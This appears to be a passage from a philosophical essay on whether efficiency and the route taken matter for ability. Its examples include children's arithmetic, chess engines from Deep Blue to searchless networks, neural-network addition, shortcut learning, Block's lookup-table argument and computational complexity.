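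Some school standards and tests consider how children reach an answer as well as whether it is correct. Under the Common Core standards, which many American states adopted, children in first grade may add by counting on, but by the end of second grade they should know every sum of two one-digit numbers from memory. In England, eight- and nine-year-olds take a multiplication test with 25 questions and six seconds to answer each. Six seconds is enough to recall 7 × 8 but leaves little time for adding sevens, so the limit helps teachers see which method a child is using.

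Efficiency is an imperfect guide to skill. In a 1988 study of first-graders, Siegler described a group he called "perfectionists", who knew their sums well but counted unless they were very sure of the answer. They recalled answers less often than the children he called "good students", yet did about as well on standardised tests. A teacher who judged them only by how often they counted would have underestimated them.

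### Fast and slow chess

Chess players compete under several time limits, so the same people can be compared at different speeds. Each player commonly has 90 minutes or more in a classical game, but has ten minutes or less in blitz. The International Chess Federation keeps separate ratings for classical chess, blitz and an intermediate form called rapid.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) examined blitz tournaments in which players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9. This doesn't contradict the near-zero correlation in the reasoning test, because that study compared people's accuracy with the pace they chose, whereas Burns compared how well people played with a lot of time and with very little.

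Even with a correlation of 0.9, a player's classical rating can differ meaningfully from the one predicted from blitz results. If ratings in a group have a standard deviation of 200 points, the predictions would typically be off by about 87 points. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 87 points above an opponent can expect to score about 62%, compared with 50% between equal players.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) studied games from an internet chess server and world championship matches. They found that the difference between two players' ratings predicted the winner less accurately as time limits tightened. They concluded that slow processes, such as working through possible moves and replies, matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Weiner and colleagues cite related evidence that, even in speed chess, stronger players spend longer on selected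 difficult moves and blunder less.

Most of what makes someone good at classical chess therefore also helps in blitz, but some players need time to show part of their ability. The chess federation publishes separate classical, rapid and blitz ratings, so it doesn't have to decide which one measures real chess skill. Anyone choosing a team for a blitz tournament can use the blitz rating.

### Success through ability

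Some philosophers explain knowledge as success through ability, an approach known as virtue epistemology. Ernest Sosa's *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) uses the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. If a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target due to the wind rather than the archer's skill. Similarly, Sosa holds that a person has basic knowledge when their belief is true because of their competence.

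John Greco defends a similar view in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010). He holds that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right, because their ability is an important part of why they did. This excludes lucky guesses, as well as a student who copies a neighbour's correct answers, even if the neighbour is always right. The student may be very good at copying, but the answers are correct because of the neighbour's ability in mathematics.

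Outside help makes the test harder to apply. Jennifer Lackey objects that a visitor who asks a stranger for directions can come to know the way, even though the stranger's knowledge explains most of why the visitor's belief is true. If a small contribution is enough for credit, it is harder to explain why the copying student gets none. Greco can reply that the visitor used judgement in deciding whom to ask and whether to believe the answer, but the theory gives no precise measure of how much a person has to contribute.

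Sosa's account of competence allows for slowness. A child who works out 8 + 7 by counting to fifteen on her fingers, and always gets it right, succeeds because she can count, so her answer is accurate, adroit and apt. Sosa uses "adroit" to mean showing competence, without the deftness the word suggests in ordinary English. A competence, for him, is a disposition to succeed when one tries under suitable conditions. An archer who takes five minutes over each shot, in an awkward crouch, has that disposition if the arrow always hits.

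Guthrie's standard, the minimum outlay of time and energy, makes more sense as a way to compare people who can already do something than as a further requirement for being able to do it. Two archers who never miss both deserve credit for their hits, and the one who needs less time and effort is more skilled. If the standard were a requirement, a child who found that 8 + 7 is 15 by counting carefully would not know it, which is hard to accept.

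Time can still matter in Sosa's and Greco's accounts, since both treat an ability as relative to suitable circumstances, which can include a time limit. The archer who needs five minutes to shoot can hit the target reliably in an empty field, but would run out of time in an individual Olympic match, where archers have twenty seconds for each arrow.

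## Does it matter that a machine's route is unlike a human's?

A slow method can still be one that people recognise, but some machines get their results by methods that no person could follow. People often take this as a reason to doubt that these machines have the abilities they seem to have. Chess programs and neural networks that do arithmetic are good test cases because researchers know a fair amount about how both work.

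### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

A program of this kind looks ahead by considering each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming both players will choose their best move. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead, six by each player, leads to 30^12 final positions, or about 5 × 10^17. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the match. At that speed, it would have needed more than 130 years to choose one move.

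Deep Blue avoided most of this work with a standard technique called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins its queen. It can then discard the second move without checking the other 29 replies, because the opponent will take the queen. If the program examines the best move first every time, pruning cuts 30^12 positions to about 2 × 30^6, or 1.5 billion, and still gives the same answer. To get closer to this ideal, Deep Blue's chips generated captures before quieter moves.

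In three minutes, Deep Blue could look about twelve moves ahead along every line that pruning hadn't ruled out. At its average speed, it examined roughly 23 billion positions in that time. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. If both figures are right, Deep Blue examined more than 200 million times as many.

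Chess players don't seem to become strong by examining more positions. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes a 1938 study in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud about positions from tournament games. Masters and grandmasters analysed no more possibilities than the players just below them, but they concentrated on better ones. Another psychologist, Neil Charness, followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. At the end, the player analysed positions no more extensively than at the start.

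### Was it brute force?

In 1950 the engineer Claude Shannon distinguished two kinds of chess program. The first examines every line of play to a fixed depth, and the second uses rules of thumb to pick out promising lines. Hoekenga classes Deep Blue as mostly the first kind, with some elements of the second. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told her that using brute force in a game with formal rules "doesn't tell us anything at all interesting about intelligence".

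John Searle, another philosopher, thought the only worthwhile question a chess machine could help answer was how grandmasters narrow down so many possibilities so quickly. Deep Blue's designers hadn't tried to answer it. Searle denied that Deep Blue played chess at all, because it didn't know that one piece was a knight and another a rook. He considered it a tool that people used to play chess, much as they use an abacus to do sums.

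The label "brute force" is only partly fair to Deep Blue, which was more selective than its critics suggested, though far less selective than a grandmaster. Campbell and his co-designers wanted an uneven search because a human player, Mike Valvo, had beaten one of their earlier machines by looking much further ahead than it did. Deep Blue followed some lines well beyond twelve moves, especially where one side's threats left the other with only one good reply, and gave up about two moves of depth elsewhere in exchange. Its score for a position drew on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. After the defeat in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time improving the scoring.

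When critics told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked, "How do you know?" They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything their brains do.

McDermott doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did, but he thought their method, whatever it is, would look just as blind if someone wrote it out as a program. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past. The right one seems simply to occur to the player, and we call this insight. If a computer did the same, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000.

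De Groot's study can't refute this, since thinking aloud reveals only what a player is aware of. McDermott has a good answer to anyone who thinks that a series of mechanical steps can't produce intelligent play. His answer is weaker against Dreyfus and Searle, who mainly complained that Deep Blue taught us nothing about how people think, which could be true even of a machine that plays chess perfectly. His reply also doesn't show that Deep Blue was efficient. If nobody knows how much hidden work a grandmaster's brain does, we can't use that work to show that Deep Blue's 23 billion positions were a reasonable number.

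### Chess programs since 1997

Later programs give a better idea of how much search good chess requires. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It could search less because it had a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. The network suggested which moves to examine and estimated who was winning.

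Examining fewer positions doesn't necessarily mean using less computation. A large network takes much longer to evaluate each position, and AlphaZero had the same number of ordinary processor cores as Stockfish, 44, plus four specialised processors. Its training used about 5,000 specialised processors for nine hours. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, which would take a person about 84 years to play at one game a minute without a break.

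Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues removed the explicit search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a network to estimate the chance of winning a chess game after any move. To play, it rates each of the 30 or so legal moves and picks the highest-rated one, without working through the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have relied on memorised positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before.

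The network's training did depend on search, however. It learned from Stockfish's estimates for 15.3 billion moves, each taking a twentieth of a second to produce. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce them all. The network still didn't match Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move was rated 636 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, the network would score about 2½ points in 100 games against it.

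Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network on games in which an earlier program had searched 600 positions for each move. Their network can choose a move after processing only the current position. Playing this way, it had a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

Researchers often call such networks "grandmaster-level", but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the term. The paper points out that the ratings come from fast online games and contests between programs, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits.

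| Player | Positions examined | Where its judgement of positions comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human grandmaster | About 100 per move (Hassabis's estimate) | Study and play |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million per second | About 8,000 features, mostly set by hand |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 60,000 per second | 44 million games against itself |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 2024 | About 30 per move | Stockfish's estimates |
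| Monroe and colleagues' network, 2026 | 1 per move | Games between programs that search |
| Stockfish 18, 2026 | Over 500 million per second on the best hardware | A neural network trained on another program's estimates |

The strongest chess programs still search. Stockfish's developers say version 18 searches 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average. They trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a ratings list from 19 April 2026 that puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Leela, using versions of the network that Monroe and colleagues describe, has nevertheless won several recent tournaments in which Stockfish took part.

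AlphaZero played far better than Deep Blue while examining about one two-thousandth as many positions per second, which supports the complaint that Deep Blue was wasteful, at least by that measure. But fast, extensive search has remained useful. The best program of 2026 examines even more positions than Deep Blue did, and the networks that play without search learned from programs that use it. None of these later results changes the fact that Deep Blue could beat the world champion within the match's time limits in 1997.

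### How neural networks add

Most people learn to add by working from right to left and carrying. Neural networks can learn very different methods. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers on a scale that returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. They found that the trained network used trigonometry.

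A twelve-hour clock shows how the method works with smaller numbers. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, so 7 + 8 should equal 3.

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The number 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine. For 7 these are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87.
3. Combine the two using the standard formulas for adding angles:

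 cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

 sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

4. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean 90°, which is the angle for 3. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

The right answer scores highest, but only narrowly. A second circle, on which each hour is a step of 150°, widens the gap. On that circle 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five such circles.

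Few people would think of adding this way, but the method is general within its range. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

Language models seem to add differently again. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traces how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer at around 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Parts of the last-digit path were also active in text that contained no written sum, for example when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

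When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This didn't match what they had found inside the network. McDermott called introspection "a lousy way to theorize about thinking", and a language model's account of its own arithmetic appears no more reliable.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied several other language models and concluded that they did arithmetic using many separate units in the network rather than a single procedure. Each unit responded to a simple pattern and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. For 47 + 36, one unit might raise the scores of answers between 80 and 90 and another those of answers ending in 3, so only 83 would be raised by both.

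The two findings partly agree, because the paths that Anthropic's researchers traced also combine partial clues. They differ mainly in how organised they take those clues to be. The two teams also studied different models, so each could be right about its own.

### A general method or a shortcut?

Millière and Rathkopf reject mechanistic chauvinism and propose testing instead whether the model's computations are general and flexible. A store of memorised sums fails because it can't handle a new sum. The trigonometric network passes for numbers up to 112. A collection of simple patterns is harder to judge, because it passes only if the patterns also give right answers on sums the model hasn't seen.

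The usual reply to Millière and Rathkopf is that strange methods often turn out to be shortcuts, rules that work on ordinary test cases because some superficial feature happens to accompany the right answer. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and then miss a cow on a beach. BERT's reliance on shared words was the same kind of shortcut. On this view, evaluators should be suspicious of an unfamiliar method until they have changed the superficial features and tested the system again, even though the method isn't wrong in itself.

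Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order but move as usual, tests whether a player's skill extends to unfamiliar positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the network built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2750 in standard chess but dropped closer to amateur level in Chess960. The shuffle also hurts human players, because it makes their memorised openings useless. A program that searches works out consequences from the rules, so it depends less on whether a position looks familiar. Search examines more positions and is less like a person's route, but in this case it is probably the more general one.

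But a lower score on a changed test doesn't always mean that the model had been using a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at these. When Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, the models did worse, and the two researchers took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting through an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly unless they could run code. The models may therefore have understood the analogy but miscounted.

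Researchers can look inside a system to tell whether it lacks a method or has one that something else blocks. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, did this with a Leela network playing without search. The network processes a position in 15 successive layers, and they calculated which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first partway through but not at the end. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network finally chose a quiet move instead.

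To check whether the network had looked ahead or had only hit on the right move by a rule of thumb, the researchers paired each position with a slightly altered version, such as one with a piece added or removed. They chose alterations that strongly affected the network's output but had little effect on a weaker network's, which made simple cues an unlikely explanation. They then transferred the network's internal activity from the altered position to the original, one square at a time. Transferring the activity for the square where a piece would land later in the winning line had an unusually large effect on the output. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in puzzles that the network solved, so the network appeared to be looking ahead normally in the puzzles it got wrong.

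Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned bias towards safe moves was overriding the result. When they adjusted the network's activity to counter this bias, the network gave the right answer in 71.7% of cases. It therefore contained both a fairly general method and a shortcut, and the shortcut overrode the method in these puzzles.

The shortcut probably helps in most ordinary games. The final layer, where most of the overriding seems to happen, also raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. But the experiment didn't include unfamiliar kinds of position, such as those in Chess960, so it can't show how well the network's look-ahead would work there.

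Millière and Rathkopf describe similar interference in arithmetic. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained first memorised its practice sums. Even after it developed the trigonometric method, the memorised answers kept harming its performance on new sums until further training removed them.

More computation can sometimes correct a shortcut. In 97% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the network rated its winning chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so comparing the resulting positions would have exposed the mistake. Monroe and colleagues' network solved 93.5% of a set of puzzles when it chose a move directly. When it rated the position after every legal move and picked the best, it solved 97.2%, at about 20 times the computation.

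### Strange intelligence

Even very strong systems make mistakes that look absurd to people. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position in which White could checkmate immediately with the queen. A strong Leela network, playing without search, gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations involving one pawn. A strong human player with time to think would very rarely miss such a move.

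Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect AI systems to make bizarre errors. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments. A system built very differently from a brain may combine abilities in ways that people don't, so it may excel at something hard and fail at something easy. Neither one bizarre error nor a high score on an IQ test is therefore enough to determine whether a system has broad ability.

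Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Some critics concluded that classifiers only appear to recognise objects. But Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which do not prove that people lack general intelligence.

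This argument does not excuse every failure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that odd errors are insufficient on their own. Repeated failures still count under their definition, because each kind of task a system fails at narrows the range of goals it can achieve. For example, a network's drop to amateur level when the pieces start in a different order is much stronger evidence about its chess ability than one missed checkmate.

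Errors on one kind of problem can also be a poor guide to overall ability. Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of a Leela network on chess puzzles alone. It improved more at solving them than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 rating points.

An AI system that solves problems differently from people is harder to test. An examiner who watches a student solve a quadratic equation can safely assume the student can add 7 and 8, because people who can do the first can almost always do the second. Nobody has that kind of experience with which abilities go together in a new AI system, so an evaluator has to test the easy cases as well as the hard ones.

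## If any amount of inefficiency is allowed, is a giant lookup table intelligent?

A lookup table stores an output for every possible input, so it only has to look up the answer. The table of 8,100 products used to find 47 × 36 is a small example. Anyone who thinks only results count has to decide whether a much larger table, with a sensible reply to anything a person might say, would be intelligent.

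In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine built around a giant lookup table. He used it to attack a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Block's machine can do this, but he thought it plainly had no intelligence.

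### Aunt Bertha's replies

Block imagines a machine that uses a list written by a huge team of programmers. The list contains every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
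3. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. The machine continues in this way until the hour is over.

Block concludes that the lookup table has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The man seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters supply all the moves.

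Block thinks that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, so his view isn't mechanistic chauvinism. He rules out one kind of process, looking up stored responses, as too simple, but admits he can't say exactly what a richer process would need.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the lookup table's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that it can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block replies that someone stranded on an island for 25 years would also know nothing of recent events but could still be intelligent.

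### How big is the table?

A conversation of 1,000 characters is about a minute of speech. With an alphabet of 30 (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30^1000 possible strings of that length, or about 10^1477. The visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole string, the table would need about 10^1397 universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character, as if each new character were a choice between two equally likely options. That still leaves about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible strings.

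The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 17 bits a second, so each extra second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. If the table filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than an atomic nucleus, it would cover 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds.

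The real limit is lower because a signal takes time to cross a large machine. Allowing for this cuts the conversation to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre would be limited to a conversation of 5.6 seconds.

Block had expected this objection. He estimated that an hour's conversation would take roughly 10^1500 strings, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. Pruss (2024) gives a similar argument, and agrees that nobody could build the machine and that the argument doesn't depend on building it.

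### Polynomial and exponential growth

The table becomes unmanageably large so quickly because its size grows exponentially. Computer scientists describe how the time or memory a method needs grows with the size of the problem, *n*, which might be the number of digits in a sum or characters in a conversation. The growth is polynomial if the amount needed stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, multiplied by a constant. It is exponential if the amount grows like a fixed number raised to the power of *n*, such as 2^*n* or 10^*n*.

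When *n* is 10, *n*² is 100 and 2^*n* is 1,024, so the two step counts are not very far apart. When *n* is 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes the 10,000 steps of the *n*² method in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but it would need about 40 trillion years for 2^100 steps. With a computer a thousand times faster, the *n*² method could handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time, while the 2^*n* method could handle problems only ten units larger, such as 110 digits instead of 100.

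Multiplication shows how this affects a system's abilities. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² one-digit products and some adding, so the number of steps is polynomial in *n*. Repeated addition takes up to 10^*n* additions. The times below assume a billion additions a second.

| Digits in each number | One-digit products in long multiplication | Repeated additions | Time for repeated addition | Entries in a stored table |
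|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 to 99 | Under a millionth of a second | 8,100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^9 to 10^10 | 1 to 10 seconds | 8.1 × 10^19 |
| 15 | 225 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1 to 12 days | 8.1 × 10^29 |
| 20 | 400 | 10^19 to 10^20 | 300 to 3,000 years | 8.1 × 10^39 |

Repeated addition works for 47 × 36, but nobody could finish multiplying two 20-digit numbers that way this century. With long multiplication, a patient person could do the 400 one-digit products on paper in an afternoon. Both methods give the same answers for small numbers, but a system that uses long multiplication can solve far more problems than one that uses repeated addition. In this case, inefficiency limits what the system can do as well as increasing the resources it uses.

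More time would help repeated addition but not the stored table, much as more memory helped only one of Miller and Chomsky's two devices. Block accepts a similar contrast between people and his machine. If people had unlimited memory and never died or got bored, they could probably go on talking sensibly for ever, but his machine would reach the end of its stored conversations. He points out, though, that this comparison depends on what happens inside people and the machine, so anyone who relies on it has already accepted that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether something is intelligent.

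In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that the distinction between polynomial and exponential resource use matters to philosophy as well as engineering. A finer distinction, such as between *n* steps and 2*n*, depends too much on the details of the computer. The distinction between a finite and an infinite number of steps is too coarse, because it ignores differences we care about, such as the difference between finding a solution and checking one.

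Aaronson gives an example from mathematics. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would have said that this larger prime was known. Aaronson suggests this is because mathematicians had a quick way to write out the digits of the first number, in a number of steps proportional to how many digits it has, but no similarly quick method that they could prove would find the second. If he is right, people already take efficiency into account when they decide what someone knows, at least when the differences are enormous.

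Aaronson also argued that because Block's table is finite, a program that passes a Turing test of limited length must exist in principle. Anyone who thinks no computer could ever pass must therefore make a claim about efficiency: that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim.

### Can a limit on cost exclude the table?

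At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing an added condition in the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he argued that speed is essential to intelligence. He argued that a creature that can't work out what matters around it quickly enough to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complicated it is.

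But speed can't be the whole of intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a comment reproduced by New Savanna, imagines a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejects relativity, atoms and evolution. If he could think a thousand times faster, he would probably write thousands of mediocre papers. This is compatible with Dennett's point, which was about being too slow to cope, but it suggests that extra speed may add little once a thinker is fast enough to cope.

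Block gives several replies to Dennett's condition. One is that adding it means conceding Block's main point, because the condition concerns how the system produces its answers. Another is that "avoids an exponential explosion" is ambiguous. It might mean that the resources the system needs never grow exponentially, in which case people might fail, since nobody has shown that human brains avoid exponential methods altogether. Or it might mean only that the system can meet its needs for long enough to do the job, in which case some version of Block's table might qualify if the test is short enough.

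Deep Blue would have failed on the stricter reading because its search still grew exponentially. Even with perfect pruning, each further move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 5.5. The machine won because it could look far enough ahead before that number became unmanageable.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, rewrites the condition to exclude the table by requiring that a system be able to reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had complained that Dennett's condition was ad hoc, added only to exclude the table. Shieber replies that a ban on exponential storage is a precise way to rule out memorised answers, which were what seemed wrong with the table.

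He also argues that an examiner can check this without opening the machine. Suppose the examiner draws 100 questions at random from all the possible ones, and the machine answers more than 75 sensibly. If it could handle only half of all possible questions, it would do this well about 1 time in 500. With 1,000 questions and the same success rate, the chance would be about 1 in 10^27. The examiner can therefore be almost certain that the machine has a general ability. If the conversation lasts more than a minute, the machine can't be a lookup table, because the table wouldn't fit in the universe.

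Shieber accepts that this is very strong evidence rather than logical proof, and that some other argument against the Turing test might still succeed. But his reasoning applies well to current systems. Many language models fit on a one-terabyte disk. By his formula, a lookup table of that size, with one bit per entry, would cover less than three seconds of speech. Such a model may have memorised a lot of text, but if it can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge brings up, it isn't using Block's table.

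### Could the table be a rewritten mind?

Dennett and Shieber both try to exclude the lookup table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, instead doubts that the table is stupid.

McDermott first argues that if a team of people build the table by acting out all of Aunt Bertha's possible conversations, the machine only passes on their thoughts after a delay, so entering it for a Turing test would be cheating. He therefore supposes that someone has written an ordinary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a remark, updates its record of what she believes and works out what she would say. He assumes that such a program could have beliefs and other mental states, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experiences.

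Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does. One standard technique is to replace a loop with its repeated steps written out one after another. McDermott applies an extreme version of this to the Aunt Bertha program.

1. Make a separate copy of the part that works out a reply for every remark the judge might type. By his estimate there are about 10^367 possible remarks.
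2. In each copy the remark is now fixed, so do all the reasoning in advance and keep only the finished reply and the updated beliefs.
3. Within each copy, do the same for every possible next remark, and continue until the hour is used up.

The result is a list of about 10^17,500 instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". Once every conversation has been followed to its end, the program no longer needs its record of beliefs, because the replies already reflect those beliefs, and what remains is Block's table. The rewriting never changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table.

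The lack of a clear dividing line doesn't settle the question, however. Removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves something that isn't a heap, although no single grain makes the difference. The steps in McDermott's process also add up to a large change, from a program that works out each reply after it receives a question to a table whose replies were all ready before the conversation began. Block could say the thinking happened during the rewriting, just as the programmers did the thinking in his own story.

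McDermott's argument makes Block's conclusion less obvious. He thinks people imagine a clerk who looks up replies without understanding them, and then attribute the clerk's lack of understanding to the whole system. The table he describes is harder to dismiss as unintelligent because it contains the results of everything the original program would have thought, although it only plays those results back.

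### Does exponential cost matter in practice?

The case against exponential methods is strongest for large problems, and many real problems are small. If one method takes a million times *n*² steps and another takes 2^*n*, the exponential method is faster for every problem up to size 29. In Aaronson's more extreme example, an exponential method that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps is far faster than a polynomial method that takes *n*^10,000, at any size people are likely to meet. He still defends the distinction between polynomial and exponential because, in practice, polynomial methods have usually turned out to be usable and exponential ones have not.

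In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern responds to people who expect AI to stay weak because many useful tasks become exponentially harder as they grow. He argues that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, while people often need only a good answer to a typical case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nobody knows a method that is quick in every case, but researchers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest.

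Gwern adds that a system can use faster or additional hardware, or change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. He is right that a steep growth rate on paper doesn't show that a system will fail at the cases it meets. An evaluator who wants to know whether a program can plan delivery routes should test it on that task.

But these workarounds don't help with repeated addition, which is slow in every case, not only the worst. Multiplying by any 20-digit number that way takes at least 10^19 additions. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the time from 3,000 years to three, but adding three digits to the number would raise it to 3,000 again.

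They don't rescue Block's table either, although he tries something similar. He suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words. There would still be about 10^586 possible 200-word strings. He also suggests storing fewer conversations and covering the gaps with tricks, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

McDermott replies that such tricks are just programming. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine to repeat it. Block's table needs a separate set of conversations for every possible name. A program can replace them all with one rule that stores the name and repeats it when asked. This saves an enormous amount of space because the rule works for any name, even one that nobody thought of in advance. Every such saving replaces stored answers with some computation, so a machine small enough to build would no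 longer be the one that Block compared to a toaster.

### Is waste what is wrong with the table?

If Block is right, the table refutes the claim that sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, but not the claim that reliable results are enough for a capability. Block says that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour, and his argument depends on it. Harding and Sharadin would probably agree, given their verdict on a Kevin who had memorised every vase.

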